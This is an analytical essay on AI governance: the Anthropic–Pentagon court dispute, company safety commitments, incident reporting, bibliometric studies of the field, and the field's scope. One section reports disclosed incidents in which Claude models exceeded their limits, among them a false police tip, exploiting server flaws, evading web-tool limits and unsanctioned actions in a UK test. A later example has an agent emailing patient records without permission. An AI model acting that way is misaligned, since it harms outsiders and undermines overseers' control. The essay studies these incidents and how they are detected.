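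On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the appeals decision conflicts with the California ruling and gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also argues that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The appeals decision still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects a rehearing because the same court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

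Before the dispute, Anthropic's terms governed part of what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon could fairly object that nobody elected Anthropic, and that in a democracy the law should set the limits on how a government uses its tools. Sceptics make a similar argument about accountability against safety frameworks. The objection is weaker where the law sets few limits. For example, states are still negotiating over autonomous weapons and have no treaty on them.

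The Pentagon then governed Anthropic through its power as a customer. It excluded the company as punishment for keeping its usage limits, which it could do without a statute forbidding them. Anthropic's lawyers warn that other companies now risk the same treatment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The courts are governing both sides, since each has had to justify its conduct to judges who can overrule it.

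### Who noticed the false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, an unusually detailed account of its own models' misbehaviour. The paper describes four kinds of action on real systems: running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

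In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains, it used the tip form to say that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of a suspect.

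The police system marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic notified the other agencies involved, briefed the White House, began changing its training and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

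People who count company rules as governance can cite this case, since only the company could connect the tip with its model. Anthropic also disclosed something embarrassing that California's incident rules probably did not cover, because they focus on death, injury and catastrophic risk. But the company's instructions had a gap, and Anthropic took months to detect the result through its monitoring. The public also has to rely on Anthropic's judgement of how serious the cases were, because the report does not name the organisations affected.

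Earlier incidents in 2026 show what outsiders can add:

| Incident | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests | Anthropic, by searching its records | It told those affected and searched far more records |
| Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in a UK government test | The UK's AI Security Institute | The institute published a report and stopped enabling internet access as standard |
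| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip | Anthropic | It told the police and suspended internet access in internal evaluations |

In the UK test, the model went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI published its findings on 4 August without waiting for the developer to decide whether to tell the public.

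The break-ins give more direct evidence that outside scrutiny helps. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models had done, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it came across a set that the search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might not have done so then if it hadn't had to prepare the transcripts for METR.

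### Researchers who work with and for developers

METR depends on developers for the records it studies, and much of the field also has ties to them. Dafoe, for example, moved to Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper that anticipated today's safety frameworks, had co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as from universities and research institutes. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists together promised more than $10 million for an AI Safety Fund to support independent research.

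The worry is that people will be too lenient with companies that might employ them, fund them or give them access to models. A researcher can do this without being dishonest, for example by choosing a question that developers will find useful over one that might get them fined. The dispute over the pause pledge shows a subtler problem. The LessWrong commenter's understanding of the policy came partly from conversations with Anthropic employees. Those conversations made a policy that could be revised seem firmer than it was, while people without such contacts had only the text.

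But outsiders with no ties often lack the knowledge to write a useful rule. Someone who has never run an evaluation may not know that a model that is supposed to have no internet access can still have it, as happened in the four break-ins. People who move from a developer to a regulator can bring that knowledge, and people who move the other way may improve the company's rules from inside.

Ties therefore matter more for some work than others. A developer's former employee can invent a better test for dangerous capabilities, and others can check whether it works. The same person is a poor choice as sole judge of whether the old employer kept a promise, especially if they still own shares in it. Disclosing funding and shareholdings would help, as would a waiting period before auditors could join a company they had audited. Open data also helps: Zhu relied on Claude for much of the coding,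 but has released the texts and codes so that critics can repeat the work with other people or models.

### Evidence that would decide the question

If company rules reliably shape conduct, a company should usually keep a commitment that goes against its interests, even when no law enforces it. Sceptics expect the company to usually revise or reinterpret the commitment before having to comply. To test these predictions, researchers need a promise with a clear trigger, a date when the trigger occurred, a real sacrifice for the company in keeping the promise, and enough access to see what it did.

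Anthropic provided evidence for both predictions in the same week. It published the policy without the pause pledge on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei, and two days later it refused to give up its usage limits. No law required the refusal, and the company lost Pentagon business because of it. But the limits also helped the company's reputation, whereas a pause would have held back its whole business while rivals continued. This may mean that companies keep commitments when they can survive the consequences, but two decisions by one company cannot establish that.

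A better test would follow all twelve developers over several years and count only the occasions when keeping a commitment conflicted with the developer's interests. Annual reports of full compliance would be weak evidence, because a promise is easy to keep when it never requires anything inconvenient. A documented decision to delay a profitable release because a framework required it, while a competitor went ahead, would be much stronger evidence. SB 53 also allows a comparison between promises in developers' legally enforceable frameworks and similar promises made elsewhere. If developers keep the enforceable promises but drop the others, the law explains much of their compliance. If they keep both about equally often, the sceptics will have to explain why.

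The AI Office already receives every update from the companies that signed the EU's code, so it can see which commitments changed and when. To learn whether a company changed a commitment just before keeping it would have become burdensome, the office would also need dated test results, which its inspectors have the power to request.

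## Which disciplines does the field draw on, and do they work together?

Many problems in AI governance need several kinds of expert. If the AI Office obtained a developer's dated test results, a computer scientist would have to explain what the tests measured, a lawyer would have to work out whether the company had broken a rule, and someone would have to judge how much the results mattered. It is less clear whether the experts learn from one another or just work side by side.

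### One reporting duty and eight disciplines

A duty to report serious AI incidents is a good test case because many governments want one and the details are hard to get right. For example, an update to a large developer's model might cause triage tools from five vendors to rank more of the urgent patients over 80 too low. If a legislature wanted to require someone to report such problems, experts from different disciplines would start with different questions.

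| Discipline | Question about the duty | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Who must report what, to whom and by when, and what follows if they don't? | Interpreting statutes and judgments, comparing legal systems |
| Economics | Does a company gain more by reporting or by keeping quiet? | Models of incentives, statistics on what firms do |
| Computer science | What can a system record, and can anyone trace a failure to its cause? | Building tools and testing them |
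| Ethics | Which events ought to count, and whom does the company owe an explanation? | Analysing concepts and arguments, often through test cases |
| Management | Will the person who notices a problem tell someone who can act on it? | Interviews, surveys and case studies of organisations |
| Public administration | Can an agency make use of the reports it receives? | Studies of how agencies carry out policies |
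| Political science | Who will support the duty, and who will block or weaken it? | Comparing countries and past cases, models of bargaining |
| Science and technology studies | How did people settle on this idea of an "incident", and what does it leave out? | Watching people at work, interviews, history |

Lawyers would look first at what existing law covers. Medical-device law requires the vendors to report serious incidents, but it generally does not reach the developer, whose update caused the trouble. Lawyers would also ask how much a vendor has to know before the duty applies. If an 84-year-old waits two hours too long and then dies, the vendor could nearly always blame the illness, so a duty that depended on proof of cause would produce few reports. Requiring reports on mere suspicion would bring in many deaths in which the tool played no part. Lawyers would also consider when the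 deadline starts, because a company that took three months to notice the problem could still meet a deadline of fifteen days from discovery.

Economists would compare the cost of reporting with the cost of silence. Suppose a report costs a vendor €2 million in repairs and lost sales, while the fine for hiding an incident is €10 million and the regulator finds out 10% of the time. Silence costs €1 million on average, so a vendor that cares only about money keeps quiet. Reporting becomes cheaper once the chance of being caught passes 20%, which is one argument for protecting whistleblowers. The legislature could also lower the cost of reporting, for example by keeping vendors' names confidential. But if the duty to report starts only when the vendor discovers an incident, a heavier fine also gives vendors a reason not to look for incidents, so the law might have to require them to monitor for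 them as well.

Monitoring helps only if somebody has enough data. Suppose each tool normally ranks 12% of urgent patients over 80 too low, and the update raises this to 15%. A vendor with records of 200 such patients would find 30 mistakes instead of the expected 24, and chance would produce a result that bad about one time in eight. The combined records of all five vendors would show 150 mistakes among 1,000 patients instead of the expected 120, which chance would produce less than one time in 200. Nobody will know to combine the records unless each report names the underlying model and its version, so computer scientists would want the tools to log both automatically.

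Statistics can't determine which events should count. A nurse may see that a patient looks grey, ignore the tool's low score and send him straight to a doctor. He comes to no harm, but the tool has failed as badly as it would have with a less attentive nurse. Philosophers distinguish harm from the risk of harm, and would ask why a duty to report should depend on luck. They would also ask who should be told about the failure. Telling every patient the tool ranked too low would alarm many who were fine, but telling only the regulator would leave injured patients without the information they need to make a claim.

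Management scholars would study how the report moves through the organisation. The nurse has to think it worth filing, a manager has to pass it on, and someone at the vendor needs the authority to act. A hospital that files many reports may have a bad tool or staff who aren't afraid of blame, so ranking hospitals by their number of reports could penalise those that report honestly.

Scholars of public administration would ask how the officials who receive the reports handle them. Five officials who each handle one report a day, 200 days a year, can deal with 1,000 reports. If 5,000 arrive, they need a quick way to find the 1,000 that matter most. The medical-device authority and the AI Office also have to agree which of them reads a report about a triage tool.

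Political scientists would expect the final text to reflect bargaining as well as need. Companies that have to report benefit from a narrow definition, and a developer's home government may not want foreign regulators to learn about flaws in a model that its own army uses. The Paris Call offers a chance to study this. If its signatories later share no more about serious incidents than similar countries that stayed out, their promise to share this information probably achieved little.

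The word "incident" would interest researchers in science and technology studies because it suggests a moment when something breaks. Nurses' attention can fade without any such moment, and then nobody files a report. A researcher who spent weeks watching the department might still notice, and so might people with no professional role. *Global AI Governance* (Zhong, Do and colleagues, 2025) cites Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, whose flaws ordinary users exposed. That is a reason to let patients and their families file reports too.

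### Putting the answers together

Several of these answers conflict. A broad definition covers slow harms and near misses but could bring the agency more reports than it can handle. Heavy fines encourage companies to report what they know but also discourage them from finding out more.

One solution is to split the duty. Companies would have to report deaths and serious injuries within days or pay a fine. They could report near misses in confidence and without penalty, on a standard form that names the model and version, and the agency would search the forms for patterns. Similarly, pilots in the United States have been able to report near misses in confidence since the 1970s to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate them. These reports would still not reveal the nurses' fading attention, so the agency might also have to send observers to a few hospitals each year.

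A legislature could instead collect eight separate expert memos. That would be multidisciplinary work, in which several disciplines study a subject side by side. In interdisciplinary work, they combine their concepts and methods. Here, the lawyers would write the model's version number into the statute because the computer scientists had shown that nobody could pool the reports without it.

The difference has practical consequences. If lawyers and engineers had been in closer contact, for example, legislators might have foreseen the doubts about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

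### The range of the *Oxford Handbook*

*The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock and colleagues, shows how many disciplines have taken up the subject. It has 49 chapters in nine sections and more than a thousand pages.

| Section | Chapters | One of its subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction and overview | 5 | The history of earlier technologies |
| Value foundations | 7 | Accountability |
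| Building a regulatory ecosystem | 6 | A permit programme for AI |
| Frameworks and approaches | 4 | System safety |
| Assessment and implementation | 5 | Audits |
| Views from the public, affected communities and activists in the industry | 5 | The role of workers |
| Economic dimensions | 5 | Technological unemployment |
| Domestic policy applications | 5 | Health care |
| International politics | 7 | NATO and military AI |

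The book contains a lot of knowledge relevant to incident reporting, but no chapter title mentions the subject. Someone drafting a duty to report incidents would have to do most of the combining themselves, using the chapters on accountability, system safety, audits, public organisations and workers, and perhaps the one on health care.

The list of authors supports the same conclusion. Thirty of the book's 49 chapters have a single author, including six of the seven on values and four of the five on economics. The seven editors hold posts in public policy and administration, international affairs, economics and politics, and one is also affiliated with a philosophy department. None has a post in law or computer science, although specialists in both wrote chapters. In a review for *Computer Law & Security Review*, Kevin Macnish recommended the book as a starting point for understanding how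 different disciplines view the subject.

Sole authorship is only weak evidence that the disciplines work separately, since a philosopher who writes alone may have read a lot of law. The handbook's table of contents shows that the field is at least multidisciplinary, but it can't show much more than that.

### Technical AI governance

The clearest examples of disciplines working together come from technical AI governance, which produces technical analysis and tools to support governance decisions. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues set out its agenda in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which first appeared in 2024. They give it three roles: finding where action is needed, judging whether a proposed measure would work, and building the mechanisms people need to enforce or comply with a rule.

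They sort the open problems mainly by the ability people need, and then by what it is applied to, which may be data, computing power, models and algorithms, or deployed systems. The example of the faulty update makes these abilities easier to understand.

| Ability | What it would mean in the triage case |
|---|---|
| Assessment | Measuring whether the update made rankings worse for patients over 80 |
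| Access | Letting outside investigators test the model without handing them a copy |
| Verification | Confirming that the version under test is the one the hospitals used |
| Security | Protecting the model's weights and patients' records during the investigation |
| Operationalisation | Turning the words "serious incident" into something that staff or software can check |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Spotting that five vendors' problems come from one model |

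Technical governance overlaps with AI safety, but different people often use the results. A safety researcher might change a model so that it ranks older patients correctly. A researcher in technical governance might work out how a regulator could confirm that the developer had made the change. The EU's computing threshold for models with systemic risk depends on technical governance, because a law can use such a threshold only if someone can count the operations used to train a model.

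*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) is a recent example of operationalisation. It derives a list of AI-specific sources of risk from the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15), which address these sources without naming them. Engineers can use the list to assess a system, and others can compare it with existing catalogues of AI risks to see what the law leaves out.

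The paper also shows how quickly such work can go out of date. It came out in September 2026 but gives the original start dates for the high-risk rules, which the EU had postponed in July. The passage probably predates the postponement. The mistake does not affect the list of risks, but an engineer who relied on the dates would have the wrong deadline.

Technical tools also leave the most disputed choices open. A program can count how many patients over 80 the tool ranked too low and send an alert when the figure passes 15%. Someone still has to justify the 15% limit and decide who receives the alert. If programmers choose the limit because the software needs a number, they decide how much harm is acceptable without the ethicists, managers and patients who should have been involved.

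### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

Researchers can check whether people in different parts of the field collaborate by looking at who writes papers together. Roytburg and Miller did this for AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from the 2020–2025 proceedings of twelve computer science conferences: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics, fairness or security.

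They kept any paper that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers with only safety terms were labelled safety, those with only ethics terms were labelled ethics, and those with both were labelled mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed papers (9.5%).

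Roytburg and Miller then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper, because including them made the network too sparse to analyse. They found that 83.1% of the links were between people in the same camp. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

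These percentages imply that for every 100 links between two safety researchers, there were about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between a researcher from each camp. If people in that network had paired up without regard to camp, about 51% of the links would still have been within one. The actual share is far higher, and it also passed the study's own statistical tests, so the camps' sizes alone don't explain the separation.

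Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as mixed, 27% as safety and 22% as ethics. But the 83.1% figure leaves no room for links to mixed authors. The 77 ethics links, 100 safety links and 36 cross-links add up to 213, and the 177 links within a camp are exactly 83.1% of that total. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left mixed authors out of this figure or assigned each of them to a camp. If they left them out, the finding describes fewer than half of these authors, and if they assigned them to camps, it depends on how they did so.

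The 51% may also overstate the overlap, because a person with many papers has many chances to use a term from the other list. It still suggests that a good number of people work on both subjects at different times, although few papers cover both.

The study's most quoted result will probably be the claim in its abstract that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but the corresponding figure in the results, 88.1%, is for the best-connected 5% of authors. To get it, Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and checked how many ran through a few people. They also repeated the test after randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels among the authors.

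| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains between camps that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains between camps that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs that a chain of five links or fewer connects | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Most of the chains run through a few prolific authors even when the labels are random. The concentration is therefore mostly due to co-authorship patterns at these conferences, where some people write with very many others, and is only weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics. The last row is better evidence, because pairs from different camps are harder to connect than chance would predict.

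However, a chain of five links or fewer connects only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, a lower share than for safety–ethics pairs. The share for pairs of safety researchers is 23.6%. Ethics looks more like a collection of small groups, often with no close connection to each other, than a single closed group.

### What the conference study leaves out

The study covers no journals in law, politics, economics or public administration, so it can't show whether lawyers work with computer scientists. It examines only one divide among people who publish at computer science conferences. Co-authorship also misses some of the influence between disciplines, because a lawyer can learn a lot from an engineer's paper without the two of them writing one together.

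The labels cause a more specific problem for AI governance. Roytburg and Miller list "AI governance" and "AI regulation" as ethics terms, but "dual-use AI" and "AI arms race" as safety terms. Their instructions to the language model also described governance as part of ethics. A paper on treaties to prevent an AI arms race could therefore count as ethics, safety or mixed, depending on its wording. The study doesn't show whether governance researchers connect the two camps, although people who study treaties, audits or incident reports would be natural candidates.

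Roytburg and Miller link the divide to arguments over whether extreme risk distracts from present harm and whether calls for justice are specific enough to act on. Conferences and funding could explain it too, and the network data can't separate these causes. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, and shared tests that a model passes only if it both resists misuse and treats groups fairly. A shared test would be especially useful for the triage tool, since a vendor could otherwise meet a safety standard for the average patient and leave fairness to another department.

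### Five complete answers in 61 papers

A review of papers can also show whether proposals combine different kinds of knowledge. Batool and colleagues checked whether each of the 61 papers they reviewed covered who governs, what they govern, when in a system's development they do so, and how. In the preprint, only five papers covered all four. Twenty concentrated on how to govern AI and neglected matters such as who should do it and when. Eleven papers identified data as something to govern and nine identified AI systems, but none included the people who design and build the systems.

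Even the count of five may be too high, because it includes the paper whose only answer to who governs is "multiple parties". That answer would be little help to a hospital that needed to know who should report the faulty update.

Batool and colleagues adopted the organisational definition of AI governance from Mäntymäki and colleagues. Four of the five complete papers proposed measures at the organisational level, and none of the ten proposals at the national or international level was complete. The definition could have affected which papers the reviewers judged relevant, but it is unlikely to have affected the search, which used only the terms "governance" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence".

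The four questions probably mattered more. "When" meant a stage in developing an AI system, from planning to deployment. A company procedure can easily name one, but a paper on how courts should treat AI evidence may have no reason to. National rules can fit the scheme, since a duty to report incidents could specify the vendor, the system, the period after deployment and a standard form. But papers about institutions will tend to look incomplete under a scheme designed around a system's development.

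The review also excluded book chapters and reports, which removed a lot of work by philosophers, lawyers and policy institutes. This rule would have excluded all 49 chapters of the *Oxford Handbook*.

In a later version of the review, Batool, Zowghi and Bano analysed 28 articles and sorted the proposals into the same five levels. That version's abstract does not give the count of complete answers, so "5 of 61" should be cited only as a result of the preprint.

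### Maps of the literature

Bibliometric studies count and map publications without a close reading of each one. Three of them cover parts of AI governance, and their results depend heavily on the search terms.

In *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) looked for research on the kinds of system that the Act bans or treats as high-risk. In October 2024, the Web of Science database listed more than 220,000 publications on AI, about 6,000 of which also mentioned governance or regulation. Adding search terms for each kind of system and removing irrelevant results left 510 publications. The journal *Sustainability* published the most of these, with only 14, and *Computer Law & Security Review* published 12.

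Kim and colleagues see the variety of journals as a sign of interdisciplinary interest. It shows that many disciplines have taken up the subject, but not that they read each other's work. The keywords are more informative. The 510 publications had 1,478 keywords, and no two keywords appeared together in more than five publications. Once the researchers dropped pairs that occurred together just once, only 75 keywords were left in the network. Authors who share a set of problems would normally repeat more of the same combinations.

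Some of that variety comes from the search. Education was the largest category, with 186 publications, and "self-regulated learning" was among the common keywords. Teachers use the phrase for students planning and checking their own study, not for regulating AI. The search for "regulation" probably picked up some papers on this topic, so the study overstates how much research there is on governing AI in schools.

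In *AI spring and its regulation discourse*, Debelak, Pevcin and Hržica (2026) used a narrower search. Each publication had to match terms for AI, for legal accountability, for public governance, and for a body or framework such as the EU, the OECD or international law. They found 209 publications, and the yearly number rose from nine in 2020 to 86 in 2025.

The keywords formed seven clusters with few links between them. One concerned management and accountability, another data protection and automated decisions, and a third autonomous weapons and the state. Legal and policy analysis was the most common kind of work, while technical and empirical studies played a smaller role. Debelak and colleagues conclude that the field is still fragmented, although it is becoming more interdisciplinary.

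The study also examined co-citation, where a later paper cites two earlier works together. It found three clusters: one on ethics and society, one on law and regulation, and one on the overlap between technical work and policy. A few legal works linked the legal and technical discussions. Co-citation is better evidence of contact between disciplines than shared keywords, because whoever wrote the later paper must at least have known about both works. The study therefore offers some evidence of interdisciplinary exchange as well as of fragmentation.

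Debelak and colleagues acknowledge that its strong European focus comes partly from the search. The search would have excluded a paper on Chinese or Kenyan AI law that mentioned no European or international body. One of the seven clusters concerns advance directives and end-of-life decisions, which suggests that a few unusual papers can form a cluster in a collection this small.

*Semantic Mapping of AI-for-Government Research* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that research on AI in government and public administration is becoming more integrated. The researchers started with 3,957 publications, kept 3,207 usable abstracts, and used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then linked any two abstracts whose lists were very similar.

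Only 1,811 of the abstracts had such a link, so more than two-fifths had no close neighbour. The linked ones fell into 108 groups, nine of them with more than 50 papers. The network's modularity, a measure of how strongly it divides into separate groups, was about 0.78, which is high, since the maximum is 1. On this evidence, the field looks more divided than integrated. Similar wording doesn't show that people have worked together, and a single map can't show change over time. To support the claim that the literature is coming together, the researchers would have to compare abstracts from different years, such as 2018 and 2025.

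### The same word in three professions

Combining disciplines can be hard even when experts meet in person. Zhong and colleagues invited three experts to speak at the United Nations Science Summit: a lawyer, someone from a non-governmental organisation (NGO) in the Global South, and a specialist in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Each spoke for 20 minutes, then all three joined a half-hour discussion. Two researchers coded the transcripts and looked for common ground.

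They found four shared principles, which they called dynamism, experimentation, inclusivity and paradoxical governance. But the experts meant different things by them. Dynamism meant flexible legal structures to the lawyer. To the NGO expert it meant that governance should keep adjusting to global inequality, and to the computing specialist it meant that systems should change in response to users' feedback.

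All three could therefore support a "dynamic" duty to report incidents and still disagree about its text. The lawyer might add a clause requiring a review every two years, the NGO expert might want countries without a leading developer to vote in that review, and the computing specialist might want a button on the nurse's screen. A committee could adopt all three ideas, but adding only the word "dynamic" to the text would include none of them.

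Zhong and colleagues treat the three meanings as complementary and build them into a five-phase plan for global governance. The meeting usefully illustrates the problem but is weak evidence for the plan. One lawyer can't represent the whole discipline of law, and principles this general would be hard for anyone to reject. The researchers also combined the three meanings themselves after the meeting. A harder test would have been to ask the three experts to agree on one paragraph of a rule.

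### What would show that a single field has formed

The evidence so far fits a multidisciplinary field with some interdisciplinary areas, most clearly technical AI governance. People would not all need the same training for AI governance to be a single field. Public health, for example, includes doctors, statisticians, engineers and economists, but most of them learn enough epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads through populations, to follow an argument based on it.

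Shared journals are one sign that disciplines work together. The best candidate in the bibliometric studies is *Computer Law & Security Review*, which ranked second by number of articles in one study and first by citations in another, but it is still mainly a law journal. It would be stronger evidence if computer scientists regularly published their main results there and lawyers sent theirs to a computing conference, with reviewers from both disciplines judging each paper.

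The compulsory courses in degree programmes would also be informative. The IAPP's certificate prepares people for compliance jobs but does not train them in research. If graduates from several universities had all learned to read a statute, assess a model evaluation and interview the people a system affects, employers and journals could start to assume those skills. A programme that let each student stay within one department would do little to build that shared set of skills.

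A common method may take longer to develop. Incident analysis could become one, as accident investigation did in aviation, because it requires technical evidence, knowledge of organisations and a judgement about responsibility. Researchers would have to agree on what an incident report should contain and how to distinguish a fault in the model from a mistake by the vendor. They would also need enough public reports to practise on.

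Cross-citation is the easiest sign of disciplines working together to measure, but it is easy to misread, because a computer scientist can cite the AI Act in the first sentence of a paper and never use it again. Researchers could take all the papers on incident reporting from a given period and compare how often lawyers and computer scientists cite each other with what chance would predict. They could then read a sample of the citing passages to find cases where a finding from the other discipline changed the proposal, such as a legal definition rewritten after its author learned what a system can log.

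Laws offer another test of whether the disciplines work together, one that doesn't depend on academic habits such as where researchers publish. If new reporting forms include the model's version, can be used to report near misses and go to an agency with enough staff to read them, somebody has combined the work of several disciplines.

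## Where does AI governance stop?

A legislature that requires companies to report AI incidents must decide which incidents count. Specialists disagree about whether AI governance covers cases such as an army field hospital using the same triage tool as a civilian one, or harm caused by an AI agent that a nurse had told to free up beds. The answer matters because a ministry that treats a problem as defence or energy policy may never consult anyone who understands AI.

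### Military and national-security uses

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Negotiators settled this clause in the final stages of talks, according to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law. *Recital 24*, part of the Act's preamble, gives three reasons for the exemption: the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of member states, international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force, and security agencies have their own operational needs and national rules. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

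The Council of Europe's AI convention has separate exemptions for national security and national defence. A state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence" altogether. The drafters took that wording from the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps defence out of all the organisation's work.

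ECNL (2023), a European group that works on civil-society law, argued against a blanket security exemption while states were still negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention. It pointed out that human-rights treaties already let a state restrict rights for national security, but only through clear law and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) still found a "blanket exemption" in the final text. That phrase is slightly too strong, because a state may choose to apply the convention to its security agencies, and human-rights law binds them anyway. But the convention's own requirements on risk management and oversight do not apply to agencies that a state leaves out.

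The appeal to international law works better for weapons than for an army's other uses of AI. The law of armed conflict has rules about whom soldiers may attack, but it is little help in deciding whether triage software ranks patients correctly.

The AI Act does not apply to a triage tool that only the army uses. If the company that builds the tool also sells it to civilian hospitals, the company has to comply with the Act, but the army's own use stays exempt. If the army then opens its field hospital to civilians after an earthquake, the army has to make sure that the tool complies, because a recital brings humanitarian use back within the Act. The Act also covers ordinary police work, but Verfassungsblog warns that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, and one agency may use the same face-recognition system to look for spies and for burglars.

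These exemptions limit the scope of two legal texts, not the field. Schwab and colleagues had good reason to leave defence out of their twenty-jurisdiction study, because they were counting published rules and many military rules are secret. But if the field always excluded defence, it could not address autonomous weapons or the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the military may use Claude.

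### Chips, energy and data

Governments can also influence AI by controlling what developers need to build it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for starting with computing power, because it is measurable, developers of leading models need it, and governments can act on it early. US export controls use computing thresholds to restrict powerful AI chips, as *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) notes. The executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in 2025 also required reports from cloud companies with clusters of machines that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had very fast connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

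One can argue against including inputs in AI governance because chips, electricity and land have many other uses and their own specialists. Control over chips may also be becoming less effective. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites the argument that such control is partly obsolete because anyone can download very capable models, some of them small enough to run on consumer hardware.

Disputes over energy and land have become the most public of these. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) report in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that San Francisco, New York State, the Canadian city of Hamilton and Thailand have all temporarily halted data centre construction. Officials may see these halts as planning policy, but many of the protesters want to slow AI down.

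A workable test is whether a rule would have been written in the same form if AI did not exist. If not, it counts as AI governance. Export rules with limits chosen for AI chips count, as do rules on the data used to train high-risk AI systems. A council's moratorium on building a data centre also counts if the council adopted it because of AI, even if the data centre would have had other uses too. General privacy laws do not count, nor do ordinary building codes, even when they apply to a data centre.

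If AI governance excluded inputs entirely, a foreign ministry could negotiate limits on the most capable models while the trade ministry, which had no part in the talks, approved the sale of the chips needed to exceed those limits.

### Governance by AI

AI systems also help to govern people. *Artificial intelligence in government* (Straub, Morgan and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that 45% of US federal agencies had experimented with AI by 2020. Governments had tried using it to recognise faces, predict whether offenders would reoffend, and forecast the need for social services. *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* covers this governance by AI as well as the governance of AI.

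Organisational definitions of AI governance mostly leave out the use of AI to govern people. The definition from Mäntymäki and colleagues includes technological tools, so AI software that checks another AI system for bias would count as part of an organisation's AI governance. But a system that decides who receives a disability benefit would count only as something the organisation has to govern.

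It makes sense to separate questions about an AI model from questions about public administration. If a benefits model makes too many mistakes, the problem is with the model. But whether a state should let any formula decide who gets help is an older question, and it would arise just as much with a paper points system.

The separation fails when the system has discretion. Suppose the law grants a benefit to people who are "unable to work", and an agency trains a model on past decisions to identify them. If officials treated back pain as minor in those decisions, the model will probably do the same, in effect adding a condition that the legislature never passed. An auditor who compared the model only with past decisions would find it accurate. The case for including governance by AI is strongest here, because someone has to examine the system and the benefit rule together. It is much weaker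 for a chatbot that tells people when the benefits office opens.

The separation between academic fields makes it less likely that anyone will ask both questions. Straub and colleagues mapped 107 concepts used in the study of AI in government and found that social scientists and computer scientists had been developing their concepts in relative isolation.

### AI agents

For AI agents, the dispute is over whom the rules should address. Raji and Bashir's *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, selected from more than 3,000 search results, and excluded self-driving cars, drones and military equipment from its scope. Some of the papers describe an agent as a system that pursues a goal with little supervision. Others use the legal idea of an agent as someone who acts for a principal and owes them loyalty.

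An invented case shows how far the proposals differ. A nurse tells a hospital's AI agent to free three beds by evening, and the agent emails patients' records to a nursing home without permission.

- Lior, a legal scholar, would look for the principal by asking who was involved, who supervised the agent and who could control it. She favours strict liability, which means that the injured patients would not have to prove carelessness. Most of the burden would fall on the maker, though the hospital could share it.
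- Hughes and colleagues would give agents limited legal personhood, so that the agent could make contracts and bear responsibility itself.
- O'Keefe and colleagues would give the agent a duty to obey the law, even against its principal's instructions, without making it a legal person.
- Singapore's framework for agents, published in January 2026, keeps people accountable. One of its four parts concerns the responsibility of users.

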